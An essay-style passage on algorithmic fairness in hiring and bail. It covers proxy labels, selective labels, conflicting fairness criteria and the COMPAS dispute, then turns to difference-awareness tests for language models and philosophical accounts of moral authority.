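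Gambles can also reveal views about distribution. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* uses them to estimate how much people value different levels of life satisfaction, and reports an aversion to inequality that was unrelated to political alignment. This is some evidence that a simple sum of units leaves out something many people care about, but it doesn't establish how much inequality should count in a shortlist.

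### When the measured outcome is a norm in disguise

Many developers never write down a utility function. Instead, they train a model to predict an outcome already in the data, such as sales or hospital bills. An outcome that stands in for what the decision is about is called a proxy label. If the firm then gives jobs or help to the people with the highest predictions, it is treating the proxy as what matters, whether or not anyone meant to.

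Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied software that American health systems use to identify patients who need extra help. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people a year. The software used the predicted cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for need, because sicker people usually cost more. But Black patients have less access to care, and the health system spends less on them. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients who get extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

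An accurate model can cause this problem. Of two equally ill patients, one might see a doctor whenever he needs to and cost $10,000 a year, while the other can't get time off work for appointments and costs $6,000. Software that predicts both bills to the dollar will rank the second patient as less needy. More data would not help, because the predictions are already right. They would suit an insurer that only wanted to forecast its spending.

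The researchers also tried changing the label by retraining the software to predict a combination of health and cost. This reduced the bias by 84 per cent, according to HealthExec, which quotes them as saying that "label biases are fixable". They are right that this can be an easy repair, since the developer can keep the same patients and much of the same data. But someone still has to decide how much weight to give health and cost. The measure of health may also be a proxy. A diagnosis requires a visit to a doctor, so the records may understate illness among the people with the least access to care.

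Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus, in an article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, recommend drawing a diagram of what causes what before choosing a label. If the data don't record access to care, the developer should at least work out how ethnicity might affect access and how access might affect costs. They warn that many diagrams can fit the same data, so the developer also needs experiments and expert knowledge.

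Past decisions can distort a proxy as well. If extra help makes patients healthier, their later bills will be lower, and a model trained on those bills may rate similar patients as needing little help. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) found that existing corrections for faulty proxies are unreliable when decisions affect outcomes in this way, and developed a method that handles both problems.

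### Predicting who will return to court

Bail is a more promising case for a stated objective, because the law narrows the judge's aim. Shortly after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail. In New York, the judge is supposed to consider only whether the defendant would fail to appear in court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a model to predict failure to appear from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. Their data covered 758,027 defendants in New York City between 2008 and 2013.

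The model predicted that the riskiest 1 per cent of defendants would miss court 62.6 per cent of the time, but the judges released almost half of them. Of those released, 56.3 per cent did miss court.

Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated a policy of releasing people in order of predicted risk. If the city released the same number of people as before, missed court dates would fall by 24.7 per cent. If it kept missed court dates at the same level, it could jail about 42 per cent fewer people. In the paper's headline figures for New York, "crime" means failing to appear in court. In a national dataset of felony defendants, where the model predicted both missed court dates and new arrests, the equivalent reductions were 18.8 per cent in those outcomes and 24.5 per cent in the number of people jailed.

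These comparisons don't require deciding how many missed court dates are worth one person's freedom. A policy with fewer missed dates and the same number of people in jail is better under any utility function that counts only missed dates and jailing, both as harms. To choose a policy somewhere between the two, or one that jails more people, the city would have to put a value on each harm. Kleinberg and colleagues call the choice of threshold a normative matter.

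### Outcomes that nobody sees

The simulation has to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. This is the selective labels problem, in which the decisions under study determine whose outcomes appear in the data. The hiring firm has the same problem with the people it rejects.

The simplest solution is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. This could be badly wrong if judges notice things that aren't in the data. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, judges see that some young defendants have gang tattoos, know that these predict trouble, and jail everyone who has one. None of the released young defendants would then have tattoos, so judging the jailed ones by them would make the jailed ones look safer than they are.

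The researchers avoided this problem for part of the comparison. Defendants come before whichever judge is working that day, so lenient and strict judges see similar people. The researchers took everyone released by the most lenient fifth of judges and used the model to choose additional people to jail from that group, starting with the riskiest. They knew what these people had done because all of them had gone free.

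The next most lenient fifth of judges jailed an extra 6.6 per cent of defendants and reduced missed court dates by 9.9 per cent. If the model had chosen the same number of extra people to jail, missed dates would have fallen by 20.1 per cent. Using the model's choices, jailing only an extra 2.8 per cent could have matched the judges' reduction. The stricter judges were therefore jailing many low-risk people while riskier ones went free, not just applying a lower threshold to the same ranking of risks.

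Kleinberg and colleagues tested the full simulation, which also releases people whom judges had jailed, under a very pessimistic assumption. They assumed that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court. More than half of the reduction in missed court dates and 44 per cent of the reduction in jailing remained. The exact gains are uncertain, but the judges' errors are hard to attribute to a problem with the data.

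The researchers also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. Jailing defendants in the order given by this model achieved roughly half of the improvement that came from ranking them by predicted risk. This fits the older finding that a model of a judge can outperform the judge because it removes noise. The other half of the improvement required data on what defendants did and a decision to treat missed court dates as the outcome to avoid.

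### What else might judges care about?

A judge who releases a risky defendant may have another aim, such as letting a single parent go home to her children. If the model omits that aim, it can outperform the judge on missed court dates and still make worse decisions overall. Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted payoff bias, and they checked for several forms of it.

They found that ranking people by their risk of missing court would also reduce arrests for the most serious violent crimes by 13.3 per cent, with the same number of people released. The share of jailed people who were Black or Hispanic would rise slightly, from 88.9 to 90.1 per cent. But they could constrain the model to keep this share at or below its previous level with almost no loss in performance, though this required using each person's race or ethnicity.

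Kleinberg and colleagues had no data on jobs or families, so they relied on a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia. Eight of the 16 judges received bail guidelines based on predicted risk, and those judges changed their decisions to follow the guidelines more often. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that judges who were already pursuing their aims well would have ignored the guidelines. This argument seems too quick, because judges might also follow official advice to protect themselves from blame if a released defendant commits a crime.

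Better evidence comes from judges who can see a prediction and overrule it. If they often have important information that the model lacks, they should do better than the model when they overrule it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The remaining 10 per cent did better, so some judges seem to have useful information that is missing from the data.

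Kleinberg and colleagues are careful not to extend their claims to sentencing, where judges also consider punishment, deterrence and remorse. A judge's sentences are not necessarily wrong just because a model predicts reoffending better than the judge does. Hiring seems closer to sentencing than to bail in this respect, since firms want many things from a recruit and record only a few.

### When can an observer identify a mistake?

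The threshold formula shows why a surprising decision need not be a mistake. Suppose a judge considers an unnecessary stay in jail four times as bad as a missed court date. She should release anyone whose chance of missing court is below 80 per cent, including a defendant with a 60 per cent risk. A judge who considers the two equally bad should jail the same defendant. An observer who sees only the release cannot tell whether the judge misjudged the risk or has unusual values.

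Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, worked out what an observer needs in order to separate these explanations. Two conditions are necessary:

- Some recorded facts about a defendant affect only the judge's prediction, not how good or bad the judge thinks each outcome would be. For example, the judge may use a record of missed court dates to estimate risk, but does not consider it worse in itself to jail someone without such a record.
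- The observer can put a useful limit on how often the jailed defendants would have missed court. The near-random assignment of cases to judges makes this possible.

Without the first condition, the observer can explain any surprising pattern by assuming the judge has different values for each type of defendant. Without the second, the judge might have known exactly which defendants would fail to appear. This is a practical version of Armstrong and Mindermann's result about inferring people's preferences from their behavior. Rambachan avoids the problem by adding assumptions.

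When both conditions hold, the test compares defendants who are alike in every way that might affect the judge's values, such as race and age. Suppose that, among those with a history of missed court dates, 40 per cent of the people the judge released failed to appear. Among those without such a history, at most 25 per cent of the people she jailed would have failed to appear. No threshold can justify these choices, because she released people from a riskier group while jailing people from a safer one. If the limit for the jailed group were 50 per cent, the observer could not conclude anything.

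Rambachan applied the test to individual judges in New York City and estimated that at least 20 per cent of them make systematic prediction mistakes. According to the working paper (Rambachan 2022), these judges respond too little to the difference between clearly low-risk and clearly high-risk defendants. The figure is a minimum because the test detects only mistakes that no permitted set of values could explain. It also depends on the first condition, since a judge who fails the test may have predicted well but had values that the researcher ruled out.

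The researcher must therefore decide which values to allow. Rambachan suggests basing this choice on earlier research, on social or legal rules about what ought to matter, or on a comparison of results under several assumptions. The New York analysis allowed for the possibility that judges treat defendants more harshly because of their race. It counted such prejudice as part of a judge's utility function rather than as a prediction mistake, though this was not an endorsement. If the hiring firm used the same test, recruiters who knowingly preferred group A could pass, and the firm would need a separate norm, such as Title VII, to call their preference wrong.

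The working paper also examines the effect of replacing the judges who fail the test with an algorithm. It scores each policy by a weighted average of missed court dates and jailing, and assumes the worst about the missing outcomes. Using the algorithm only for the very low-risk and very high-risk cases where these judges make mistakes never worsened the score compared with the judges' own decisions, and improved it by up to 20 per cent. Using it for all of their cases could improve the score or worsen it by up to 25 per cent, depending on the weights. A city could therefore adopt the limited policy without agreeing on exact weights, but would have to debate them before using the algorithm for every case.

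### Teaching people a computed strategy

A stated objective can also help people decide better for themselves. The cognitive scientist Falk Lieder and his colleagues use computers to find decision strategies that are worth learning and simple enough for people to follow. They call a strategy resource-rational if it makes the best use of a person's limited time and attention, which roughly means that it maximises the value of the final decision minus a penalty for the time and attention used to reach it.

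A recruiter's choice of which files to read closely shows how this works. Suppose again that *b* is 4 and *c* is 1, that a close reading costs 0.2 units of time, and that it always reveals whether the applicant is qualified. A glance at the CV gives the recruiter a first estimate of *p*. Reading the file closely is worth 4*p* − 0.2, shortlisting the applicant straight away is worth 5*p* − 1, and rejecting her is worth 0. Comparing the three gives a short set of instructions:

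- If *p* is below 0.05, reject the applicant.
- If *p* is between 0.05 and 0.8, read the file closely and shortlist her if she is qualified.
- If *p* is above 0.8, shortlist her without further reading.

Real problems involve many pieces of information a person could look at, and the best one to look at next depends on what they have already found. Lieder and his colleagues treat each step of thinking or looking as an action that takes time or effort, and use machine learning to find a good sequence of steps. In *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020), they turned the results into flowcharts. People understood the flowcharts and applied them successfully, and their decisions improved significantly.

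Early versions of the method worked only for very small planning problems, because larger ones have too many possible strategies for the computer to consider. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) imposes a hierarchy on the problem, which greatly reduces the calculation without making the strategies worse. *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* (2022) showed people a description of the strategy while they were deciding, whereas some earlier projects taught it beforehand with video demonstrations.

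Researchers have since applied the method to a problem that resembles work in a real organisation. In *Discovering the curriculum with AI* (2024), a computer tutor taught people computed strategies for choosing between projects. These strategies made much better use of people's time and effort than the ones people found on their own, and also beat those from a general-purpose planning algorithm. People used the strategies they were taught, which performed substantially better than intuition. The researchers suggest adding such tutors to business degrees, but present the study as a proof of concept.

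This is good evidence that people can learn to pursue a given objective more efficiently, but it doesn't show that the objective is right, because the researchers use the same objective to compute the strategy and to score the results. If a missed candidate mattered no more than a wasted interview, *b* would be 1, and the recruiter should reject anyone with a *p* below 0.2 without a close reading. A tutor could teach that rule as effectively as the one with a limit of 0.05.

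The instructions also depend on the recruiter's first estimate of *p*. Suppose recruiters underrate applicants from group B, estimating a 4 per cent chance when the true chance is 8 per cent. These applications would be worth reading closely, but recruiters who follow the instructions will reject them without doing so.

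## Can a mathematical fairness criterion supply the missing standard?

The firm's utility function needed a separate penalty for the gap between the groups, and decision theory could not determine how large that penalty should be. A fairness criterion replaces the penalty with a requirement, a mathematical condition on how decisions or errors are distributed across groups. A firm can check this condition with simple arithmetic.

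### Five criteria

Most criteria use one of four rates. The selection rate is the share of all applicants the firm shortlists. The true-positive rate is the share of qualified people it shortlists, and the false-positive rate is the share of unqualified people it shortlists. The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of people on the shortlist who are qualified.

| Criterion | What it requires | The recruiters' figures for A and B | Moral idea |
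|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates (demographic parity) | The same selection rate in each group | 58% and 34% | Neither group is inherently more deserving |
| Equal error rates (equalised odds) | The same true-positive and false-positive rates | 90% and 70%; 10% and 10% | Equally qualified people should run the same risk of a mistake |
| Equal predictive value (predictive parity) | The same PPV | 93% and 82% | A place on the shortlist should mean the same whoever holds it |
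| Calibration | Among people with the same score, the same share qualified | The recruiters gave no scores | Nobody should have a reason to read a score differently for each group |
| Individual fairness | Similar treatment for similar people | Depends on what counts as similar | Like cases deserve like treatment |

The four-fifths rule is a looser version of requiring equal selection rates. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) gives the usual justification for equal rates, which is that the data may be biased and there may be good reason to expect both groups to do equally well. The audit found more qualified people in group A, but someone who thinks the auditors undervalue the colleges that group B attended would trust equal rates more than the audit.

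Calibration sounds like equal positive predictive value (PPV) but is a different condition. Suppose a program estimates each applicant's probability of being qualified, its estimates are accurate in both groups, and the firm shortlists everyone who scores 60 or 90 per cent. If 30 of the 40 people shortlisted from group A scored 90 and the rest scored 60, about 33 of the 40 will be qualified. If only ten of the 40 from group B scored 90, about 27 will be. The PPV is therefore higher for group A, even though the scores are calibrated in both groups.

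Individual fairness compares people instead of groups. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and her colleagues proposed it in 2012. In a simple version, a number *d*(*x*, *y*) between 0 and 1 measures how different applicants *x* and *y* are in the ways that matter for the job, and their chances of being shortlisted may not differ by more than that:

|P(shortlist *x*) − P(shortlist *y*)| ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

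If *d* is 0.1, the two chances can differ by at most ten percentage points. But the formula doesn't specify how close ten years of running one's parents' shop is to four years in a similar job, so somebody has to decide that.

### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an equation that links the error rates to predictive value. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified, and write TPR and FPR for the true-positive and false-positive rates. Out of all the group's applicants, the firm shortlists a share *p* · TPR who are qualified and a share (1 − *p*) · FPR who are not. Dividing the unqualified share by the qualified share gives the ratio of unqualified to qualified people on the shortlist, which is also (1 − PPV) / PPV:

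(1 − PPV) / PPV = (1 − *p*) · FPR / (*p* · TPR)

Rearranging this gives:

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same true-positive rate but different values of *p*, their false-positive rates must differ. The only exceptions are a shortlist with no unqualified people, which makes both false-positive rates zero, and a shortlist with no qualified people.

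In the hiring example, *p* is 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B. Suppose the firm corrects the recruiters' bias, and they then pick 90 per cent of qualified people and 10 per cent of unqualified people in each group. The PPV is 54/58, or 93 per cent, for group A and 36/42, or 86 per cent, for group B. The firm could change group B's list to match group A on another measure, such as PPV, but the error rates would then no longer be equal.

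| Shortlist | Qualified | Unqualified | Selection rate | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 54 | 4 | 58% | 90% | 10% | 93% |
| Group B, with the same error rates as A | 36 | 6 | 42% | 90% | 10% | 86% |
| Group B, with almost the same PPV as A | 36 | 3 | 39% | 90% | 5% | 92% |
| Group B, with the same selection rate as A | 40 | 18 | 58% | 100% | 30% | 69% |

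The last row is the best the firm could do at that selection rate. Group B has only 40 qualified applicants, so a list of 58 must include at least 18 unqualified ones.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related theorem about scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. The theorem concerns three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for qualified people in both groups, and the same average score for unqualified people in both groups. No scoring method can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates (the same value of *p*).

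A few lines of algebra show why. Let *y* be the average score of qualified people and *x* the average score of unqualified people. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to *p*, so:

*p* = *p* · *y* + (1 − *p*) · *x*, and therefore *x* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] · (1 − *y*)

For group A this means *x* = 1.5 · (1 − *y*), and for group B, *x* = 0.67 · (1 − *y*). The same *x* and *y* can satisfy both equations only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which means every qualified person scores 1 and every unqualified person scores 0. If *p* were the same in both groups, there would be only one equation and many solutions. The simplest is to give everyone the score *p*.

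The theorem doesn't depend on how the scores are computed, so it applies to a panel of recruiters as well as to software. Even perfect prediction would not make selection rates equal, since a shortlist that matched the audit exactly would include 60 people from group A and 40 from group B.

### The COMPAS dispute

This mathematics grew out of a public argument about COMPAS, a program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica analysed data from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. The first version of Chouldechova's paper (2016) reports that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of Black people and 23 per cent of white people as high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28 per cent of Black people and 48 per cent of white people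 as low-risk.

Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that its program had equal predictive value. The error rates support this, since they imply that about 62 per cent of the Black defendants and 59 per cent of the white defendants rated high-risk reoffended. Other critics of ProPublica showed that the scores were calibrated.

Both sides calculated correctly. In these data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so a program with equal predictive value for both groups had to have unequal error rates. If COMPAS had had the same error rates for Black defendants as it did for white defendants, about 70 per cent of the Black defendants it rated high-risk would have reoffended, compared with 59 per cent of the white ones. White defendants could then have complained that a high-risk rating exaggerated their risk of reoffending.

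The unequal errors still matter to the people they affect. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives everyone rated high-risk a longer penalty. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between Black and white defendants is the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false-positive rates. If a high-risk rating adds 12 months, Black defendants who would not reoffend serve an average of 2.6 months more than their white counterparts.

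The base rates are also open to doubt. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that police often arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offence, especially minor ones such as drug use. A program that predicts arrests can then overstate the risk that Black defendants pose, and it will still look calibrated because the calibration check uses the same arrest data.

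### How serious is the conflict?

An impossibility theorem about exact equality may matter little to a firm that would accept a small gap. In the table of shortlists, the group B list with 36 qualified and three unqualified people has the same true-positive rate as group A, a PPV within one point of group A's and a false-positive rate five points away. Many people would call that fair by all three measures.

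Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023) make this argument in general in *The Possibility of Fairness*, showing that slightly relaxing the requirements allows a large set of models to satisfy seemingly incompatible criteria. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets which also suggest that the practical trade-offs are smaller than the theorems imply. In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022) present a method that adjusts a trained model's decisions to find the best ones that keep the gaps in selection rates, error rates and predictive value small. In their experiments, it reduced all three kinds of gap with little loss of performance.

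How far this helps depends on the case. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which the data must come closer to perfect prediction or to equal base rates as the permitted gaps shrink. The corrected recruiters were already close to perfect. If they had instead picked 60 per cent of the qualified people and 30 per cent of the unqualified people in each group, the PPV would be 75 per cent for group A and 57 per cent for group B. Matching group A's PPV without picking fewer of group B's qualified people would require cutting group B's false-positive rate from 30 to 13 per cent. The conflict is therefore worse when predictions are poor, as predictions about people often are.

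Fairness can still be a coherent idea where a real conflict remains. A buyer can reasonably want both the cheapest house and the largest one, but will usually have to choose. The fairness criteria address different people's complaints. A qualified applicant from group B has most reason to care about the true-positive rate, since that is her chance of an interview. A manager who meets only the people on the shortlist has more reason to care about the PPV. The equation shows that the firm can't fully satisfy both, so the firm has to decide whose complaint is more serious. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately make no recommendation.

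### When a criterion hurts people

Corbett-Davies and Goel think the fairness criteria themselves are flawed, so they reject the claim that the theorems force a tragic choice. They would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone, as in the utility calculation for the shortlist. This usually produces unequal error rates, for a reason unrelated to prejudice.

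Suppose an applicant with a strong file has an 80 per cent chance of being qualified and one with a weak file has a 30 per cent chance, in either group. Group A has 60 strong files and 40 weak ones, and group B has 20 strong files and 80 weak ones. This again gives 60 qualified people in group A and 40 in group B. A firm that interviews everyone with a strong file holds both groups to the same standard, and its PPV is 80 per cent for each. But it interviews 48 of the 60 qualified people in group A and only 16 of the 40 in group B, so the true-positive rate is 80 per cent for group A and 40 per cent for group B.

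The firm could raise group B's rate to 80 per cent by interviewing about 53 of its applicants with weak files, while rejecting group A applicants with equally weak files. It could also equalise the rates by rejecting half of the strong applicants from group A, which would help nobody. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls the second approach "levelling down" and proposes a minimum rate for every group instead. If the firm had to reach at least 70 per cent of qualified people in each group, for example, it could not equalise the rates at 40 per cent. The firm may need more interview slots to meet such a minimum. *Resource-constrained Fairness* notes that giving new resources to a disadvantaged group is often easier than taking them from a group that already has them.

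In a more serious example, about bail, Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the risk of violent reoffending for defendants in Broward County and supposed that a judge should jail anyone whose risk was above 25 per cent. The least harmful way to equalise false-positive rates would be to jail white defendants above 17 per cent and Black defendants only above 31 per cent. (One passage of the 2018 version reverses these figures, but the argument works only in this order.) The judge would then jail some white defendants whose risk she considers acceptable and release some Black defendants whose risk she considers too high. If violent crime mostly happens within communities, Black neighbourhoods would suffer most of the harm from these releases.

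*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) shows that requiring equal decision rates or equal error rates often makes individuals in marginalised groups worse off, and can leave every group worse off. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) describes how a fairness rule can push a bank to lend to people who are likely to default, which damages their group's credit scores in the long run.

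A gap in error rates can still be a useful warning. In the example of the strong and weak files, 24 qualified people in group B have weak files. If the application form has no space for the kind of experience they tend to have, the firm should change the form. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that a gap does not by itself show that the information about one group is worse. Their own predictions were slightly better for Black defendants than for white ones, even though the false-positive rate was much higher. They also found that making the predictions for Black defendants less accurate could, perversely, close the gap, but the false-positive rates became equal only when those predictions were barely better than chance.

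The case for a single threshold assumes that the risk estimates are accurate and that a mistake does the same harm whoever suffers it. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that jailing a Black defendant might do more social harm than jailing a white one, and that this could justify separate thresholds. Anyone who believes the harms differ in this way will not accept their example as proof that unequal thresholds hurt people.

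Decisions can also be unfair when they satisfy calibration or ignore group membership. A bank with calibrated scores can still discriminate by judging applicants only on their postcode. If Black and white residents of each area default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank will refuse loans to creditworthy Black people who live in areas with many defaults. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, so a judge who treated men and women with the same score alike would be too harsh on women. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women for this reason.

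### Criteria that preserve inequality

Error rates, predictive value and calibration all require an answer key, a list of who was really qualified or who really reoffended. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell call a fairness criterion bias-preserving if a model that reproduces its answer key without error is certain to satisfy it. They call all other criteria bias-transforming.

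A system that perfectly copies the recruiters' decisions has a true-positive rate of 100 per cent and a false-positive rate of zero in both groups when scored against those decisions. It therefore satisfies equal error rates and equal predictive value, and fails only equal selection rates, even though it repeats every one of the recruiters' mistakes.

Wachter and colleagues classify 13 of the 20 fairness criteria listed in a 2018 review as bias-preserving, though two of the 13 qualify only if perfect prediction is possible without using a person's group. They think European equality law aims to change unequal conditions as well as prevent new discrimination, so they recommend bias-transforming criteria for decisions about people. A developer who prefers a bias-preserving criterion should be ready to justify the inequality it perpetuates.

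They open with a case from England in 2020, when school exams were cancelled because of the pandemic and the exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set grades. The algorithm fitted each school's grades to its past results, so a brilliant pupil at a school with poor results could not get the mark she deserved. It worked well on the usual measure, which is agreement with the historical pattern.

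The distinction is useful, but the term "bias-preserving" can mislead, because whether a criterion preserves bias depends heavily on what counts as the correct answer. If the firm uses the audit instead of the recruiters' decisions, requiring equal error rates no longer preserves the status quo. A model that perfectly copies the recruiters now fails the criterion, with true-positive rates of 90 and 70 per cent, and the firm has to find more of the qualified people in group B. Wachter and colleagues say that someone should decide whether the biases in the labels are acceptable before using such a criterion. Equal selection rates still have a practical advantage, since a firm can check them at any time without an audit.

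Bias-transforming criteria also have problems. Wachter and colleagues warn that blindly enforcing equal selection rates could give loans to people who cannot repay them and push more of them into bankruptcy. A common refinement is to require equal rates only among people who share some characteristic, such as income level. But the developer has to choose the characteristic, and could pick one that makes an unfair system look good. Wachter and colleagues want developers to publish these choices so that others can challenge them.

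### What the public considers fair

If mathematics cannot choose a criterion, public opinion might help narrow the choice. *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (Saxena, Huang and colleagues, 2018) reports two online experiments about loans. Participants judged several ways of dividing money between two applicants, each of which matched one of three definitions of fairness. They tended to prefer "calibrated fairness", which here means dividing the money in proportion to each applicant's likelihood of repaying and is different from the calibration of scores. When participants also learned the applicants' race, their answers gave some support to affirmative action.

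The review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) describes other experiments in which people instead favoured algorithms that equalise the rate of positive decisions across groups. It also reports that people vary widely, both between and within social groups, in whether they put equality, equity or efficiency first. Preferences also changed with the field, and one study it covers concluded that no definition of fairness has universal approval.

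Some of this disagreement may come from differences in the questions. Dividing a sum between two borrowers differs from choosing whom to interview, because an interview can't be divided. People may also guess at background that the researchers left out. Two people with the same values may disagree about giving a group extra help because only one of them assumes it has faced discrimination. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) addressed this in its hiring and bail experiments by explicitly telling some participants that the field was systematically unjust.

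The surveys are strong evidence that people will object to whichever criterion is chosen. They are weaker evidence about which criterion is right, because they describe which rules people support, and a rule can be popular without being right.

### When different treatment is fair

Every group criterion above requires some number to be equal across groups. But fairness sometimes requires a different answer for each group. An American shop that bans headwear at work can refuse an exception for a baseball cap, but the law may require one for a hijab. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that developers of language models have neglected such cases. A common test for bias changes the group named in a question and counts any change in the answer as a fault. A model that ignored group differences altogether could do perfectly well on 32 of the 37 fairness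 tests they reviewed.

A newer fairness benchmark has 16,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of them, the right answer distinguishes between groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. One score measures how often a model draws a distinction when it should, and another falls when it draws one where it shouldn't. Of the ten models tested in late 2024, two, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, had scored between 0.95 and 1 on older fairness tests but rarely got above 0.75 on the new ones.

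Telling a model to be unbiased usually made it worse at recognising real differences. After such an instruction, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged more distinctions also produced unjustified ones. More capable models were better at telling which questions called for a distinction, but no better at drawing one when they should.

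Some of Wang and colleagues' questions are descriptive, like the one about women's share of an occupation, and others are normative. One normative question is whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black or white management analysts, and the answer scored as correct is Black. Opponents of affirmative action would mark that answer wrong. Wang and colleagues accept that people may want different values, and advise users to pick the sets of questions that suit their purpose instead of averaging all the scores. A low score on the normative questions may therefore reflect a difference from the researchers' values rather than a factual error.

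Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suspect that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is the easier answer. They had ten models, including the recent GPT-5.6-Luna, decide whether a case called for equal or different treatment before answering the question. Across four sets of normative questions, this method scored best at drawing justified distinctions in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. It usually beat even a prompt that contained examples taken from the test.

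This is decent evidence that the wording of a task explains part of the earlier failures. But the score counts only questions for which the answer key calls for different treatment, and a prompt that mentions different treatment may simply make models more likely to choose it. The separate steps also let the researchers see that when they corrected a model's answer to the first step, its final decisions did not always improve, and some got worse.

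## Who may choose when the sources of guidance disagree?

The standards the firm could adopt call for different shortlists. If it keeps 58 people from group A, equal error rates require 42 from group B, the four-fifths rule requires 47 and equal selection rates require 58. A utility function could produce another number, depending on how the managers value a wasted interview. Anyone who prefers one of these standards needs a reason that is itself supported.

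A manager might choose the four-fifths rule because a federal agency published it. A colleague can ask why the agency's view should count, and the manager can answer that an elected legislature gave it the job. The colleague can then ask why elections give anyone authority over what is fair. In this regress of justification, the questions can go on forever, the answers can go in a circle, or somebody can stop at a claim that has no further support. Factual beliefs have the same problem, since nobody can show that eyesight is reliable without trusting their senses at some point.

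Often the firm can act without settling which standard is right. Adding eight qualified people from group B to the shortlist is an improvement by the utility score, the four-fifths rule, equal error rates and the expert audit, so people can support it for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. The regress becomes a practical problem at the 43rd person from group B, who would be shortlisted under some standards but not others.

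### Four accounts of authority

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, just as a baby can have an infection that no nurse has noticed. On this view, a panel, statute or formula is a good guide to the extent that it matches the moral facts. A firm that took this view would look for signs of reliability, such as agreement among people who reason from different starting points. It would give less weight to a manager's view that interviews are very costly if her bonus depends on saving staff time. But it would still have to choose between rival theories of what the moral facts are.

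Constructivists think a principle has authority if people could accept it under fair conditions. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined people choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. He meant this for a society's basic institutions, but a firm could also ask which rule people would choose if they didn't know whether they would be a manager or an applicant, or which group they would belong to.

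People choosing under fair conditions might still disagree. Suppose the firm can interview six more qualified people, all from group A or all from group B, and group B is worse placed. Someone who assumes an equal chance of being any of the applicants, the approach the economist John Harsanyi defended, has no reason to prefer either plan. Someone who wants to guard against landing in the worse-placed group, the approach Rawls defended, prefers to interview the six from group B. The firm would therefore have to defend its description of fair conditions as well as the rule it derives from them.

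Relativists tie norms to a community. Gilbert Harman argued in *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975) that judgements about what a person ought to do make sense only in relation to an understanding shared within a group. A relativist firm would study local norms and might set up its software differently in Texas and Toulouse. It would have to decide whether the relevant community is the town, the recruiting profession or group B. Relativism also seems to imply that reformers are wrong until they win, including an employer who hired without regard to race in a segregated town in 1960. Relativists can fairly answer that the town's own deeper commitments, such as its religion, condemned segregation, but someone has to judge which commitments are deeper.

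Proceduralists think authority comes from a legitimate process, whatever its result. Jeremy Waldron argued in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that people disagree about justice itself, and that majority voting respects them by giving each person's view equal weight. In a related argument about AI, Iason Gabriel says developers should look for principles that people widely consider fair, using a process that gives no party an arbitrary advantage (cited in Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

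A proceduralist firm would give the people affected by its hiring a say, publish the rule they agreed on, and follow it even if the managers disliked it. But a fair vote can produce an unfair rule. If most voters came from group A, they might approve a 5-point penalty for group B. Many proceduralists therefore hold that no vote may override certain rights, but those rights then need another source of authority.

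### Reflective equilibrium

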